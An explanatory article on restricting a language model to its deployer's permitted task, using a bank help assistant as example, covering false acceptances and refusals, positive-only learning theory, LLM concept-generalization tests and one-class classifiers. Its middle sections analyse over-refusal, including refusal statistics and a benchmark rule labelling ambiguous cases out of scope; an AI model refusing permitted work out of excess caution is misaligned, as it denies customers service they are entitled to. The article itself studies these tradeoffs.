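# Learning the boundary of a permitted task from mostly positive examples

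## What is the boundary of a permitted task, and why are examples from outside it scarce?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text that can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation on almost any subject. Companies that build products on these models often want only a few of these abilities. A bank, for example, wants a model that helps customers with banking, not with physics homework. A deployed model's permitted task is the set of requests its deployer intends it to serve. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) use the word "scoping" for trying to restrict a model to its permitted task, so that it answers requests within the task and refuses all others. They noted that shopping assistants were then giving coding advice.

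The trouble is that a bank has plenty of examples of what its customers ask and hardly any of what its assistant should decline. Long before language models existed, statisticians and computer scientists were asking whether a program can learn where a category ends when nearly all its examples come from inside it.

The running example is a bank's help assistant. A customer who asks it how to replace a lost card is making an in-scope request. A customer who asks which shares to buy is making an off-purpose request, because this bank does not want its software to give investment advice. It is a near off-purpose request because it resembles the permitted ones in subject and wording. A request for a poem about autumn is a far off-purpose request. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same difference with a banking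 system, where a customer may want an unsupported banking service or an online TV show.

The example is close to real test material. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) includes instructions for 21 imaginary assistants, one of them called "BankHelper". It may explain how to activate a card or freeze a lost one, but it must not advise on loans, investments or retirement, or supply "unrelated entertainment", which would seem to rule out the poem.

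### Two ways to be wrong

The assistant makes a false acceptance when it serves a request it should have declined, and a false refusal when it declines a request it should have served. Refusing every request would eliminate false acceptances, and answering every request would eliminate false refusals, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

Lei and colleagues score a model by the harmonic mean of A, the share of in-scope requests it accepts, and R, the share of off-purpose requests it refuses, which is 2AR / (A + R). An ordinary average would give 50 percent to a model that accepts everything (A = 1, R = 0) or refuses everything (A = 0, R = 1). The harmonic mean gives both models zero.

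An assistant can score well on both counts and still be a bad product, because the two kinds of request do not arrive in equal numbers. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 10,000 requests, of which 200 are off-purpose, and handles 95 percent of each kind correctly. It then wrongly serves 10 requests and wrongly refuses 490, so nearly three quarters of its 680 refusals go to customers with a proper banking question. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) uses a generated test with equal numbers of both kinds for detectors of off-topic requests. On such a test the same assistant would look far better, because 95 percent of its refusals would be right.

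So refusing when in doubt has a downside. In the constitution that sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". A bank would probably agree, since it pays for the assistant to answer card questions.

### Refusing harm is a different problem

Most work on refusal in language models concerns harms such as bomb recipes, abuse and malicious code. Yunis and colleagues reviewed the methods for making models refuse and found that they target general qualities such as safety, not the limits of a particular task. But an off-purpose request, such as one for a poem about autumn, can be harmless.

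The poem is wrong because of the deployment. In a writing app, the model is meant to handle the same request. *Fence* (2026), a method for building small models that screen requests, lists code-writing by a banking chatbot among the things an application may need to block, but a programming assistant that blocked it would be useless. A correct answer can also fall outside the permitted task. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) describes an assistant that should explain how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis and it gives one, it may breach regulations or professional norms even when the diagnosis is right.

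Anthropic's constitution treats two sorts of limit differently. There are some instructions Claude should never follow, whatever reason a business gives. But a business may also restrict what Claude does for its own reasons, without stating them. The constitution's example is an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee given that rule would guess that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays, and would comply. This boundary depends on what the airline wants, so studying the weather or harm would not reveal it.

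A developer can collect harmful requests once and use much of the collection to train every product. Off-purpose requests are harder to reuse, because a request that one product should refuse may be exactly what another product is for. Drawing on computer security, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues argue on LessWrong that people agree on only a few universal harms, so a deployer should start from the organization's purpose and block everything else by default instead of fighting unwanted uses case by case. This policy is attractive, but a bank cannot list every sentence in which a customer might ask about a lost card, the way a security system can list exactly who may open which file. A model has to generalize from examples of what is allowed before "everything else" has a clear boundary.

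### How a program learns a boundary

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here in scope and off-purpose. The requests it learns from are positive examples if they are known to be in scope, negative examples if they are known to be off-purpose, and unlabeled examples if nobody has sorted them.

Classifiers work on numbers, so a request usually has to become an embedding first, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. Another trained model computes these lists so that requests with similar meanings get similar ones. Each request is then a point in a space where questions about lost cards form a cluster, questions about shares lie nearby, and the poem is far away. Learning the boundary means choosing a surface in this space with the permitted requests on one side.

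The boundary a learner draws depends heavily on its hypothesis class, the set of boundaries it can choose from. A learner limited to circles will draw a circle around the card questions and include whatever else falls inside. A learner that can draw any shape might draw a tiny loop around each example it has seen, and then refuse the next customer who words the question differently. Positive examples alone do not show which of the two learners has gone wrong.

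The theory also relies on the idea of a distribution, meaning how often each kind of request appears in a given source. Last year's letters to the bank have a different distribution from the messages that people type into a chat window. Guarantees about a classifier normally apply to requests from the same distribution as its training examples, which is a problem when the requests that matter most come from a different source.

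Many classifiers return a score, and the deployer picks the threshold at which the assistant refuses. A stricter threshold means fewer false acceptances but more false refusals. Reducing both requires a score that better separates permitted requests from others.

The classifier can filter requests before they reach the language model, or the language model can sort them itself. Two common ways to make the language model do this are fine-tuning and a system prompt. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's internal numbers. In one method that Yunis and colleagues tested, the examples pair permitted requests with proper answers and all other requests with the sentence "I cannot answer that." A system prompt is text that the deployer places before every conversation, such as the BankHelper instructions. It leaves the model's internal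 numbers unchanged and relies on the model to follow it.

### Nobody logs what nobody asked

Negative examples are scarce because developers train the assistant before anyone uses it. Chua and colleagues observe that real user data is typically absent at that stage and that nobody can list all off-topic requests by hand. The bank has records from its call center, but callers rarely ask a clerk for a poem or other off-topic things they might ask for in a chat window.

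Negative examples are scarce in other fields too. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, give the example of hospitals, which record confirmed cases of a disease but don't label healthy people. On the web, a click shows interest, but the absence of a click doesn't necessarily show a lack of it. They also quote Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whose work founded much of modern learning theory. Valiant wrote in 1984 that it may be reasonable to speak of how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants." Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, trace the remark to a paper called "Deductive learning" and point out that the learner in Valiant's original theory saw only positive examples, though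 it could also query whether particular items belonged to the category.

The remark is also about how to choose negative examples, which would be a problem even if the bank could afford a million of them. One can sample elephants, but non-elephants include teapots, rhinoceroses and everything else, in no particular proportion. Hanneke and colleagues make the same observation about text. A program in training sees plenty of valid text, but there is no canonical distribution over invalid text. Anyone who collects negatives has to make up the proportions, so the collection will reflect what the collector thought of or had at hand.

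Zhang and colleagues found an example of this in CLINC, a widely used set of requests to a digital assistant that includes out-of-scope examples. They checked 100 of these examples for any connection to banking or credit cards, two of the subjects the assistant covers. Four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. A bank that tested its assistant on these examples would learn how it handles unrelated requests, such as those for poems, but almost nothing about how it handles out-of-scope requests closer to banking, such as those about shares.

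Later collections are larger but have biases of their own. For their basic test, Lei and colleagues took 3,351 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from virology to jurisprudence. This was a reasonable choice because the questions are varied and have definite answers, which makes replies easier to judge, but few people ask a bank's chatbot exam questions. Chua and colleagues had a language model generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, using random seed words to keep the requests varied, but they warn that real use may still differ significantly from this synthetic data. *Fence* describes a loop in which one component writes synthetic requests and another tries to tell them from real ones, until the synthetic requests resemble the real data. This should improve their style, but it is less clear how it would supply kinds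 of request that the real data lacked.

### Parts of the boundary that do not exist yet

The bank has not always decided where the boundary is, although the discussion so far has assumed that it has. Suppose a customer asks which of two savings accounts would suit them better. The BankHelper instructions allow general questions about account types and forbid financial advice, and this question is arguably both. More examples of questions about lost cards will not settle whether it is permitted. Somebody at the bank has to decide, and until they do, there is no right answer for a classifier to learn.

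Researchers often make such decisions, sometimes simply by declaring certain requests out of scope. For one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues wanted out-of-scope requests that were close to the in-scope ones, so they took fifteen kinds of credit-card request and excluded five that resembled the rest. The five included reporting a lost card and asking how long a replacement takes. One bank's model example of an in-scope request is therefore out of scope in a published test, though neither choice is wrong.

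Test sets can also hide the problem. Lei and colleagues had three people check every in-scope question against the assistant's instructions, and kept only those on which all three agreed. This gives clean labels but removes the requests near the boundary, so a high acceptance rate on the rest is little evidence of how the assistant handles borderline requests. To choose off-purpose questions, they instructed a small language model to label ambiguous cases as outside. This cautious rule also helps decide where the boundary lies, and a bank worried about false refusals might have labelled those cases as inside.

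Chua and colleagues remark that if a system prompt says "Chat about anything", "off-topic" loses most of its meaning. Learning a boundary makes sense only when the deployer has a fairly definite purpose, and only for the part of that purpose the deployer has settled.

### Four kinds of training data

What the bank can hope for depends on what it has to train on, and there are four main cases.

1. Positive examples alone. The bank has a file of questions that its staff have answered, and nothing else.
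2. Positive examples and unlabeled requests. It also has a log of everything that visitors typed into a trial version. Most of the log is probably about banking and some of it is not, but nobody has gone through it.
3. Positive examples and a few negative ones. Staff have written or collected some requests that the assistant should decline, with all the gaps that such collections have.
4. Positive examples and a written statement of purpose. Someone has set down in words what the assistant is for, as in the BankHelper instructions, and the model or its trainers can use that text to judge requests that no example covers.

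The next sections cover the four in this order. Deployments often mix them. For example, a bank that starts with only its file of answered questions will have a log of unsorted questions within a day of opening the chat window.

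## Can examples of permitted requests alone fix the boundary?

Suppose the bank has only its file of answered questions. Learning theorists have studied this situation since the 1980s and have worked out exactly when such a file is enough to determine the boundary of the permitted task.

### One-sided examples, two-sided errors

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a distribution D produces both permitted and off-purpose requests. The learner knows the hypothesis class, which is the set of possible boundaries, but not which boundary in it is correct. It receives n examples drawn independently from the permitted part of D and must produce a boundary. Its error is the probability that this boundary misclassifies a new request drawn from all of D.

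The bank picks an acceptable error rate ε and a small probability δ of failing to get below it because of an unlucky file. A class is learnable if some number of examples, depending only on the class, ε and δ, keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every D and every true boundary in the class.

A boundary that accepts every request fits any file of answered questions, so adding more answered questions doesn't help. A single negative example would rule that boundary out, but the bank has none.

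### Accepting only what every candidate accepts

A cautious learner can still use the closure rule. It starts from the version space, which is the set of all boundaries in the class that have every example inside. The closure is the region that lies inside all of these boundaries. The rule accepts a request if it falls in the closure and refuses it otherwise.

This rule never makes a false acceptance if the true boundary is in the hypothesis class. The true boundary is then also in the version space, so it accepts anything that every member of the version space accepts. But suppose the bank permits all card questions except those about cards for children, and no boundary in the class makes that exception. The closure can then include questions about children's cards, and the assistant will answer requests that the bank wanted it to decline.

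If the assumption holds, all the errors are false refusals. As the file grows, they become rare for some classes but not for others, and there is a simple example of each.

**Rectangles.** Suppose two numbers describe each request, and the permitted requests fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The file has three examples, at (1,2), (3,5) and (4,3). Any such rectangle that contains all three must cover 1 to 4 horizontally and 2 to 5 vertically, so the closure is [1,4] by [2,5]. The rule accepts a new request at (2,4) but refuses one at (5,3), even though the true rectangle may well include it.

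Suppose a strip runs along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four sides, just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the permitted requests. If every strip contains at least one example, the part of the rectangle outside the closure lies within the strips, so it holds at most a share ε of the permitted requests. The probability that none of the n examples falls in a particular strip is (1 − ε/4)^n, which is at most e^(−εn/4). The probability that at least one of the four strips is empty is therefore at most 4e^(−εn/4). This bound is no more than δ when n is at least (4/ε) ln(4/δ), so that many examples are enough.

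For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 351. With that many answered questions, the bank could be 95 percent confident of a rule that never serves an off-purpose request and refuses at most 5 percent of permitted ones. Real embeddings have more than two numbers. With 500, the rectangle becomes a box with 1,000 sides, and the same argument requires about 198,000 examples. A large bank might have that many, but the assumption that the permitted task is a box is much less plausible.

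**Half-planes.** Now suppose the permitted requests are those on one side of a straight line. This problem can be harder than the rectangle one, even though a line is simpler than a rectangle. The closure of a set of examples is now their convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. If the requests spread over an area, the hull fills most of it as examples accumulate. But if all requests lie on a circle, the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, which are the examples. The rule therefore refuses every in-scope request that is not already in the file, however many examples the file has.

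The circle resembles a common setup in practice. Many embedding models scale every vector to the same length, which puts all requests on the surface of a sphere, and one of the most common kinds of classifier divides the space with a flat cut.

A less cautious rule would not solve the problem. Suppose a million possible requests lie on the circle and one of them is off-purpose. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so any of them could be the off-purpose request. Suppose also that this request makes up half of all traffic, with the other half spread evenly over the rest. A file of 1,000 permitted examples leaves about 999,000 requests unseen, and nothing in it distinguishes the off-purpose one from the others. A learner that accepts most unseen requests will probably accept the off-purpose one too, and so get half the traffic wrong. If it instead refuses most of them,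 it turns away enough permitted requests to get at least about a quarter of the traffic wrong. If the bank collects a larger file, putting more points on the circle recreates the problem.

### Which classes are learnable

VC dimension, the usual measure of a class's richness, does not explain the difference. It is the largest number of points that the class can split in every possible way, which is three for half-planes and four for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. With both positive and negative examples, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable, and half-planes are if anything easier to learn than these rectangles.

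A class is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the collection of all finite intersections of its members has finite VC dimension. Axis-aligned rectangles meet this condition because two overlapping rectangles intersect in another rectangle, so the VC dimension stays at four. Half-planes do not, because their intersections include all convex polygons. For any number of points on a circle, a polygon with its corners at any selection of them contains those points and excludes the rest. The VC dimension of the intersections is therefore infinite, and half-planes cannot be learned from positive examples alone.

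Natarajan began the study of this question in 1987 by working out which classes can be learned if the learner must never make a false acceptance and must return a boundary from the class itself. Gereb-Graus, in a 1989 thesis, and Shvaytser, in 1990, studied learners that may return any boundary, even one outside the class. Lee and colleagues write that "almost no interesting classes" are learnable from permitted examples alone. They also show that the impossibility remains when the learner knows that permitted requests make up at least a certain share of the traffic.

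The theorem covers the worst case, so a particular bank may still succeed, but a guarantee requires more than examples of permitted requests. Lee and colleagues get a guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension by adding a sample of unsorted requests from a related source. Hanneke and colleagues show that letting the learner ask about particular requests also makes more classes learnable.

### Learners that must return a boundary of the right kind

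For half-planes, the closure is a polygon, which is not a half-plane. This is sometimes unacceptable, for example if the bank's software can store only a single straight cut. A learner is called proper if it always returns a member of the hypothesis class. Requiring a proper learner does not change which classes are learnable from positive and negative examples, but Ben-David and colleagues showed that it does change which are learnable from positive examples alone.

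Their proof needs only three points, which can represent card, loan and investment questions. Suppose the assistant is meant to handle either cards and loans or cards and investments, and the file contains only card questions. A learner that may return any boundary can accept card questions and nothing else. If loans were permitted and customers often asked about them, some loan questions would have turned up in a large file, so refusing them causes few errors. A proper learner has to add loans or investments, and it has no basis in the file for choosing between them. If half the traffic is about the subject it wrongly adds, half its answers are wrong, and adding more card questions to the file will not help.

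Ben-David and colleagues also disproved a conjecture by Natarajan that had been open since 1987. Natarajan had shown that a proper learner that must never make a false acceptance can succeed only if the closure of every sample is in the class. He conjectured that the same condition is necessary when the learner is allowed a few false acceptances.

In the counterexample, the permitted task is topic 1 alone, topic 2 alone, or both plus exactly one other topic from an infinite list. Suppose the file has many examples of topics 1 and 2 and no others. The closure is topics 1 and 2, which is not one of the possible tasks. The learner can infer that there is a rare third topic, but not which one, so it picks one at random from, say, 1,000 candidates. It has at most a one in 1,000 chance of picking any particular off-purpose topic, so on average it falsely accepts at most a thousandth of the traffic.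 A longer list of candidates would lower this average.

This trick works when the class meets a general condition that Ben-David and colleagues call uniform exterior separability. For every tolerance η there must be a number M, the same for all samples, such that one can list M boundaries from the class that fit the sample, and at most a fraction η of the list accepts any given request outside the closure. A class is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it meets this condition and has finite VC dimension. The class with cards, loans and investments fails the condition, because in any list of its boundaries at least half include loans or at least half include investments.

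Under this guarantee, a deployer can run the same learner twice on the same file and get assistants that serve different extra topics, and both runs count as successes.

Some classes can be properly learned only by a learner that makes random choices. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proves that, for one class, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a proper learner that makes no random choices exists. That class is defined on an infinite domain too large for its elements to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The problem cannot arise for text messages, which can be numbered this way.

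### Learning with no deadline

Older research studies learners that can receive an unlimited number of examples. E. Mark Gold introduced the model in 1967, and *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes it as a common root of much of the later research on inductive inference. The learner starts with a list of candidate languages, each a set of strings. It then receives strings from one of these languages, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string in that language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

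Gold proved that no learner can do this for a collection that contains every finite set of strings and at least one infinite set. Suppose the infinite set is all possible card questions, and an opponent chooses the order in which the learner sees them. The opponent repeats one card question until the learner guesses that this question is the whole permitted task. The learner must eventually guess this, because it might be true. The opponent then adds another question and repeats both until the learner guesses that the task consists of those two. If this goes on forever, the opponent presents every card question, so the right answer is the infinite set, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that answer.

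Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly which collections of languages can be identified from positive examples alone. Each language L in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale" set of strings such that no other language in the collection both contains the set and is a subset of L. If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a procedure for listing the tell-tales. Once the learner has seen all of L's tell-tale, it can safely guess L, because no smaller candidate within L contains those strings. In Gold's example the infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite set of card questions is itself a candidate. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, conclude from these results that most collections are not identifiable.

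This standard differs from the one in the earlier theorems. Gold's learner must eventually be exactly right, with no limit on how many examples it sees or mistakes it makes first. The bank's learner may be slightly wrong, but it must be accurate enough after a number of examples fixed in advance. A class can meet Gold's standard without meeting the bank's. This happens if requests are points on a grid and the class consists of half-planes whose edges run through grid points. A grid point on the edge of a half-plane is a tell-tale, because any smaller half-plane inside the first would exclude it, so the class is identifiable in the limit. But no fixed number of examples is enough for the bank, because it may have to wait arbitrarily long for an example on the edge.

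Negative examples would change Gold's result. A learner with both positive and negative examples could go down its list of candidate languages and guess the first one that fits every example so far. Every wrong candidate it tried would eventually conflict with an example. Positive examples alone never conflict with a candidate that contains the whole correct language and more.

A learner can also learn a task without learning where it ends. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that for any countable list of languages, a learner that sees only positive examples can eventually produce only new, valid strings, even if it can never identify the language. However, it may leave out much of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections of languages, any model in a large class of language models that covers everything valid must also produce some invalid strings. They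 found that with negative examples, a model can cover everything valid without producing invalid strings, for every countable collection.

Gold's theorem strongly influenced the study of how children learn language, since they seldom hear which sentences are wrong. Some linguists and philosophers concluded that children must be born with restrictions on the languages they will consider. That conclusion is controversial. A simpler reply to Gold is that his opponent is unrealistic, because people don't usually choose examples to mislead.

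### When the absence of examples is evidence

If the bank's file has twenty questions and all of them are about cards, we can reasonably suspect that the assistant is for cards, not for banking in general. The file doesn't rule out loans, but if they were permitted, it would be surprising for none of the questions to be about them.

*Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) made this intuition precise with the size principle. Suppose that the examples are drawn independently from the concept itself, with every member equally likely. Then n examples have probability 1/|h|^n under a concept h with |h| members if h contains them all, and zero otherwise. If a concept half as large also contains them all, the examples are 2^n times as likely under it. For instance, if card questions are half of all banking questions, twenty card questions are 2^20, or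 about a million, times as likely if the permitted task is card questions than if it is all banking questions.

The learner multiplies these factors by its prior, which is the probability it assigned to each concept before seeing the examples. To decide whether a new request is permitted, it adds up the resulting probabilities of all the concepts that include that request. This learner can refuse a loan question without ever having seen one refused.

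The standard illustration is the number game. A program has produced 2, 16 and 4, and players guess which other numbers up to 100 it might produce. Both the powers of two and the even numbers fit. The range contains seven powers of two and 50 even numbers, so the three examples favor the powers of two by (50/7)^3, or about 364 to one. With only the number 2, the factor would be about seven.

But the examples themselves always form a still smaller concept that fits. The set containing just 2, 4 and 16 has almost 13 times the likelihood of the powers of two ((7/3)^3). People reject it because they find it implausible, and that judgment comes from the prior. A learner without such a prior would refuse every request not among its examples, just as the closure rule did on the circle. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026)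 makes the related criticism that, although Bayesian accounts explain how to choose among candidate concepts, researchers usually supply the candidates by hand.

The principle also depends on where the examples came from. Suppose the bank's file comes from the card desk. Every question in it would be about cards, whether or not the assistant is also meant to handle loans. The file is then equally probable under both possibilities, so the factor of a million shrinks to one. A learner that wrongly assumes the examples come from the whole permitted task will become more confident that loans are forbidden with each question the card desk sends.

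Uneven demand weakens the evidence too. Suppose the file does come from the whole permitted task, but nine in ten banking customers ask about cards. The probability of getting twenty card questions in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so such a run favors the narrower task by only about eight to one. The bank would need to know how its customers' questions are distributed before it could infer much from the absence of other questions, and it usually doesn't know this for a new product.

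### Tests on people and language models

People reason in roughly this way, though not reliably. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) reanalyzes 12 online experiments by Lewis and Frank, in which adults learned a new word from pictures. After seeing three Dalmatians, people were less willing to apply the word to other breeds than after seeing one. But the effect disappeared or reversed when the trials with three examples came before the trial with one.

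Language models showed less of the effect in early tests. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, on the number game and a version with cities. The tests measured how closely each model's answers matched the smallest concept that fitted the examples, and whether the match improved as examples were added. When the models were asked a plain question, the match mostly didn't improve. Llama-3-8B answered yes for 85 percent of all numbers, compared with 24 percent for people. A model that drew the boundary of a permitted task this loosely would come close to accepting everything.

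The models did better when the prompt listed the properties of each number, such as being even or a power of two. GPT-4o then came close to human behavior on the number game, while results for the other models were mixed. GPT-4o could already identify such properties, scoring 0.98 out of 1 when asked about them directly, but it seems not to have used the relevant concepts until the prompt mentioned them.

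Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite error in another model. They gave o1-mini 255 sets of examples and asked about every number from 1 to 100. After a single example, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with the example. They then compared the answers with several versions of the Bayesian learner. The best match for o1-mini was a version with no prior, which picks the concept that makes the examples most probable. Such a learner favors the smallest concept available, so we would expect it to be cautious after one example.

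The results for people give a reason not to treat the size principle as settled psychology. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match, the standard Bayesian learner scored 0.36 against human answers, and a version without the size principle scored slightly better, at 0.33. For o1-mini, removing the principle made the match worse, from 0.56 to 0.65.

Newer models still generalize differently from people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 psychology experiments. One number-game trial gave the examples 15, 39 and 35 and asked whether 41 would also fit. Only two of the 11 participants said yes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, because all the numbers were odd. The size principle favors the interval from 15 to 39, which excludes 41. That interval contains only 25 whole numbers, while there are 50 odd numbers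 up to 100, so three examples favor the interval by eight to one. Either the models ignored this or their preference for neat rules outweighed it. Wu and colleagues chose this trial because the disagreement was so large, so it shows that such disagreement can happen, but not how often.

These preferences seem to come largely from pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Lepori and colleagues studied small models that had only been pretrained. They showed each model four members of a familiar category, such as sports or birds, and examined how its internal numbers changed. They could predict much of the change by averaging the embeddings of the four words and applying one fixed transformation, which strengthens some features and weakens others. The same transformation worked for categories they had not used to estimate it. A more flexible method that could adjust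 to each set of examples did no better. So the models appear to start with a general weighting of similarities and apply it to whatever examples they get. A bank that fine-tunes such a model on card questions would be starting from a weighting it didn't choose.

If all models judged similarity the same way, they might all draw the same boundary. There is some evidence that they do. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to match people on the same experiments and fail on the same ones, with some notable exceptions. But the bank should not take agreement between two models as a sign that the boundary is right, because in the trial with 15, 39 and 35, three models from different companies agreed with each other and disagreed with most people.

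*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that the data any learner sees are consistent with many solutions, and that the learner's built-in biases have to select one. Positive examples alone therefore leave the boundary to these biases, so we can predict that models with different biases will refuse different unseen requests after the same training.

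## How do one-class methods draw a boundary, and what do they assume?

If positive examples leave the choice of boundary to the learner's biases, an engineer can still choose those biases. One-class classification means learning to recognize a category from examples of that category alone. Its methods mostly favor tight boundaries, so they look for a small region that contains nearly all the examples. Engineers use them to monitor jet engines for unusual vibrations and to detect fraud, because normal records are plentiful and failures are rare. The bank could put one in front of its assistant as a filter.

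Examples of one class support a boundary from one side only, so it is hard to decide how closely the boundary should fit the data in each direction (Tax and Duin, 2001).

### Separating the examples from the origin

*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) presented the one-class support vector machine, which starts with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two requests are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 when two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster when the width σ is smaller. The kernel equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), where φ maps each request to a point in a much larger space. The method uses only the kernel values, so it never has to calculate φ.

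In the larger space, the method looks for a flat cut with nearly all the examples on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. For n examples, it minimizes

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example. The vector w gives the direction of the cut, ρ/‖w‖ is the distance from the origin, and ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short. The filter refuses a new request x if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is below ρ.

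The origin stands in for everything unlike the examples. Because w is a weighted sum of the examples, the score of a new request x is Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of its similarities to the card questions in the file. A poem about autumn resembles none of them, so its score is close to zero, which is the origin's score.

The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many examples the cut may leave out. Suppose the file has 1,000 questions and ν is 0.05, so νn is 50. Lowering ρ by a small δ adds δ to the objective, but it also reduces ξᵢ by δ for each of the k questions left out, which subtracts kδ/50. If k is more than 50, the objective falls overall, so the method keeps lowering ρ. At the optimum it therefore leaves out at most 50 questions, or 5 percent. A similar argument shows that at least 50 questions lie on the cut or beyond it.

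Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin developed in 1999 and set out again in 2004, uses a ball instead of a flat cut. It chooses a center c and a radius R to minimize

R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. The parameter ν has the same meaning as before. With the Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent, because φ then places every request at distance 1 from the origin, and a ball and a flat cut can slice the same cap off a sphere.

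So the bank can use ν to decide how many of its own card questions to leave outside the boundary, but it still has to choose σ. A very small σ draws tiny loops around individual questions, while a large one draws a smooth region that may well include questions about shares. Both settings can exclude 5 percent of the file, so choosing ν doesn't determine σ.

### A perfect score for a useless network

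These methods depend on good embeddings, and their computing cost grows at least with the square of the number of examples. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed map φ with a neural network that learns its own map while shrinking the ball. The simpler version of their method, Deep SVDD, fixes a center c and minimizes

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

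where W stands for the network's weights, Wˡ for those of layer l, and λ for the strength of a penalty on large weights. The score of a new input is its squared distance from c. The hope is that the network has to find what the examples have in common in order to bring them all close to the center.

The network can also minimize the objective without learning anything about the data. If all its weights are zero, it gives the same output for every input, and if c is free to move to that output, every distance is zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. A collapsed filter would map card questions, share questions and poems to the same point, and the objective would not penalize this.

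Their remedy is to restrict the network. They fix c at the average output of the untrained network, away from the output that zero weights would give. They also remove bias terms, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, because a network with these constants can produce any fixed c while ignoring the input. Chong, Ruff and colleagues were still working on the problem two years later in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). The designer has to block each trivial solution by hand because there are no negative examples with which to penalize a network that maps everything to one point.

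### The negatives that one-class methods assume

A tight boundary encloses the places where examples are dense. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) found that defining "dense" still involves negative examples.

Let Q be the distribution of permitted requests. Density always compares Q with some reference distribution µ. The density h(x) says how many times as common a request is under Q as under µ, and a detector accepts x if h(x) is above a threshold ρ. Now suppose we mix requests from the two sources, with ρ requests from µ for every one from Q, and label those from Q positive and those from µ negative. The probability that a request x in this mixture is positive is

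h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

which is more than one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. The best possible classifier for the mixture therefore accepts the same requests as the density detector. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that a sequence of learned classifiers approaches the lowest possible error on the mixture if and only if its accepted regions approach the dense region.

The choice of µ can reverse a decision. Suppose 2 percent of the bank's file is about travel money, and ρ is 1. If µ is everything people ask chatbots, and 0.1 percent of that is about travel money, then h is 20 and the filter accepts. If µ is everything people ask banks, and 5 percent of that is about travel money, then h is 0.4 and the filter refuses.

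One-class methods therefore still depend on negatives, because they assume how negatives are distributed. Valiant preferred not to discuss this distribution, which in his example covers non-elephants. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbor density estimates, implicitly take this distribution, µ, to be uniform, with equal probability for equal volumes of space. The one-class support vector machine and SVDD with a Gaussian kernel make the same assumption, since with enough data they too find the regions where examples are dense relative to volume.

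A uniform reference matches real off-purpose requests poorly, because they are not spread evenly through an embedding space. People ask a bank about shares far more often than they type random words. The mismatch is extreme in high dimensions. In a 500-dimensional ball, the probability that a uniformly drawn point falls within nine tenths of the radius from the center is 0.9^500, or about 10⁻²³. If card questions occupied the middle of such a ball, uniform negatives would practically never fall near them, so training would do little to place a boundary between questions about cards and questions about shares.

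The equivalence justifies the old trick of generating artificial negatives and training an ordinary classifier, provided the source of the negatives is well chosen. It also lets engineers compare detectors by counting their errors on held-out positives and on samples from µ. Steinwart and colleagues strongly doubted that positive test examples alone were enough to measure a detector's distance from the true dense region with guaranteed accuracy.

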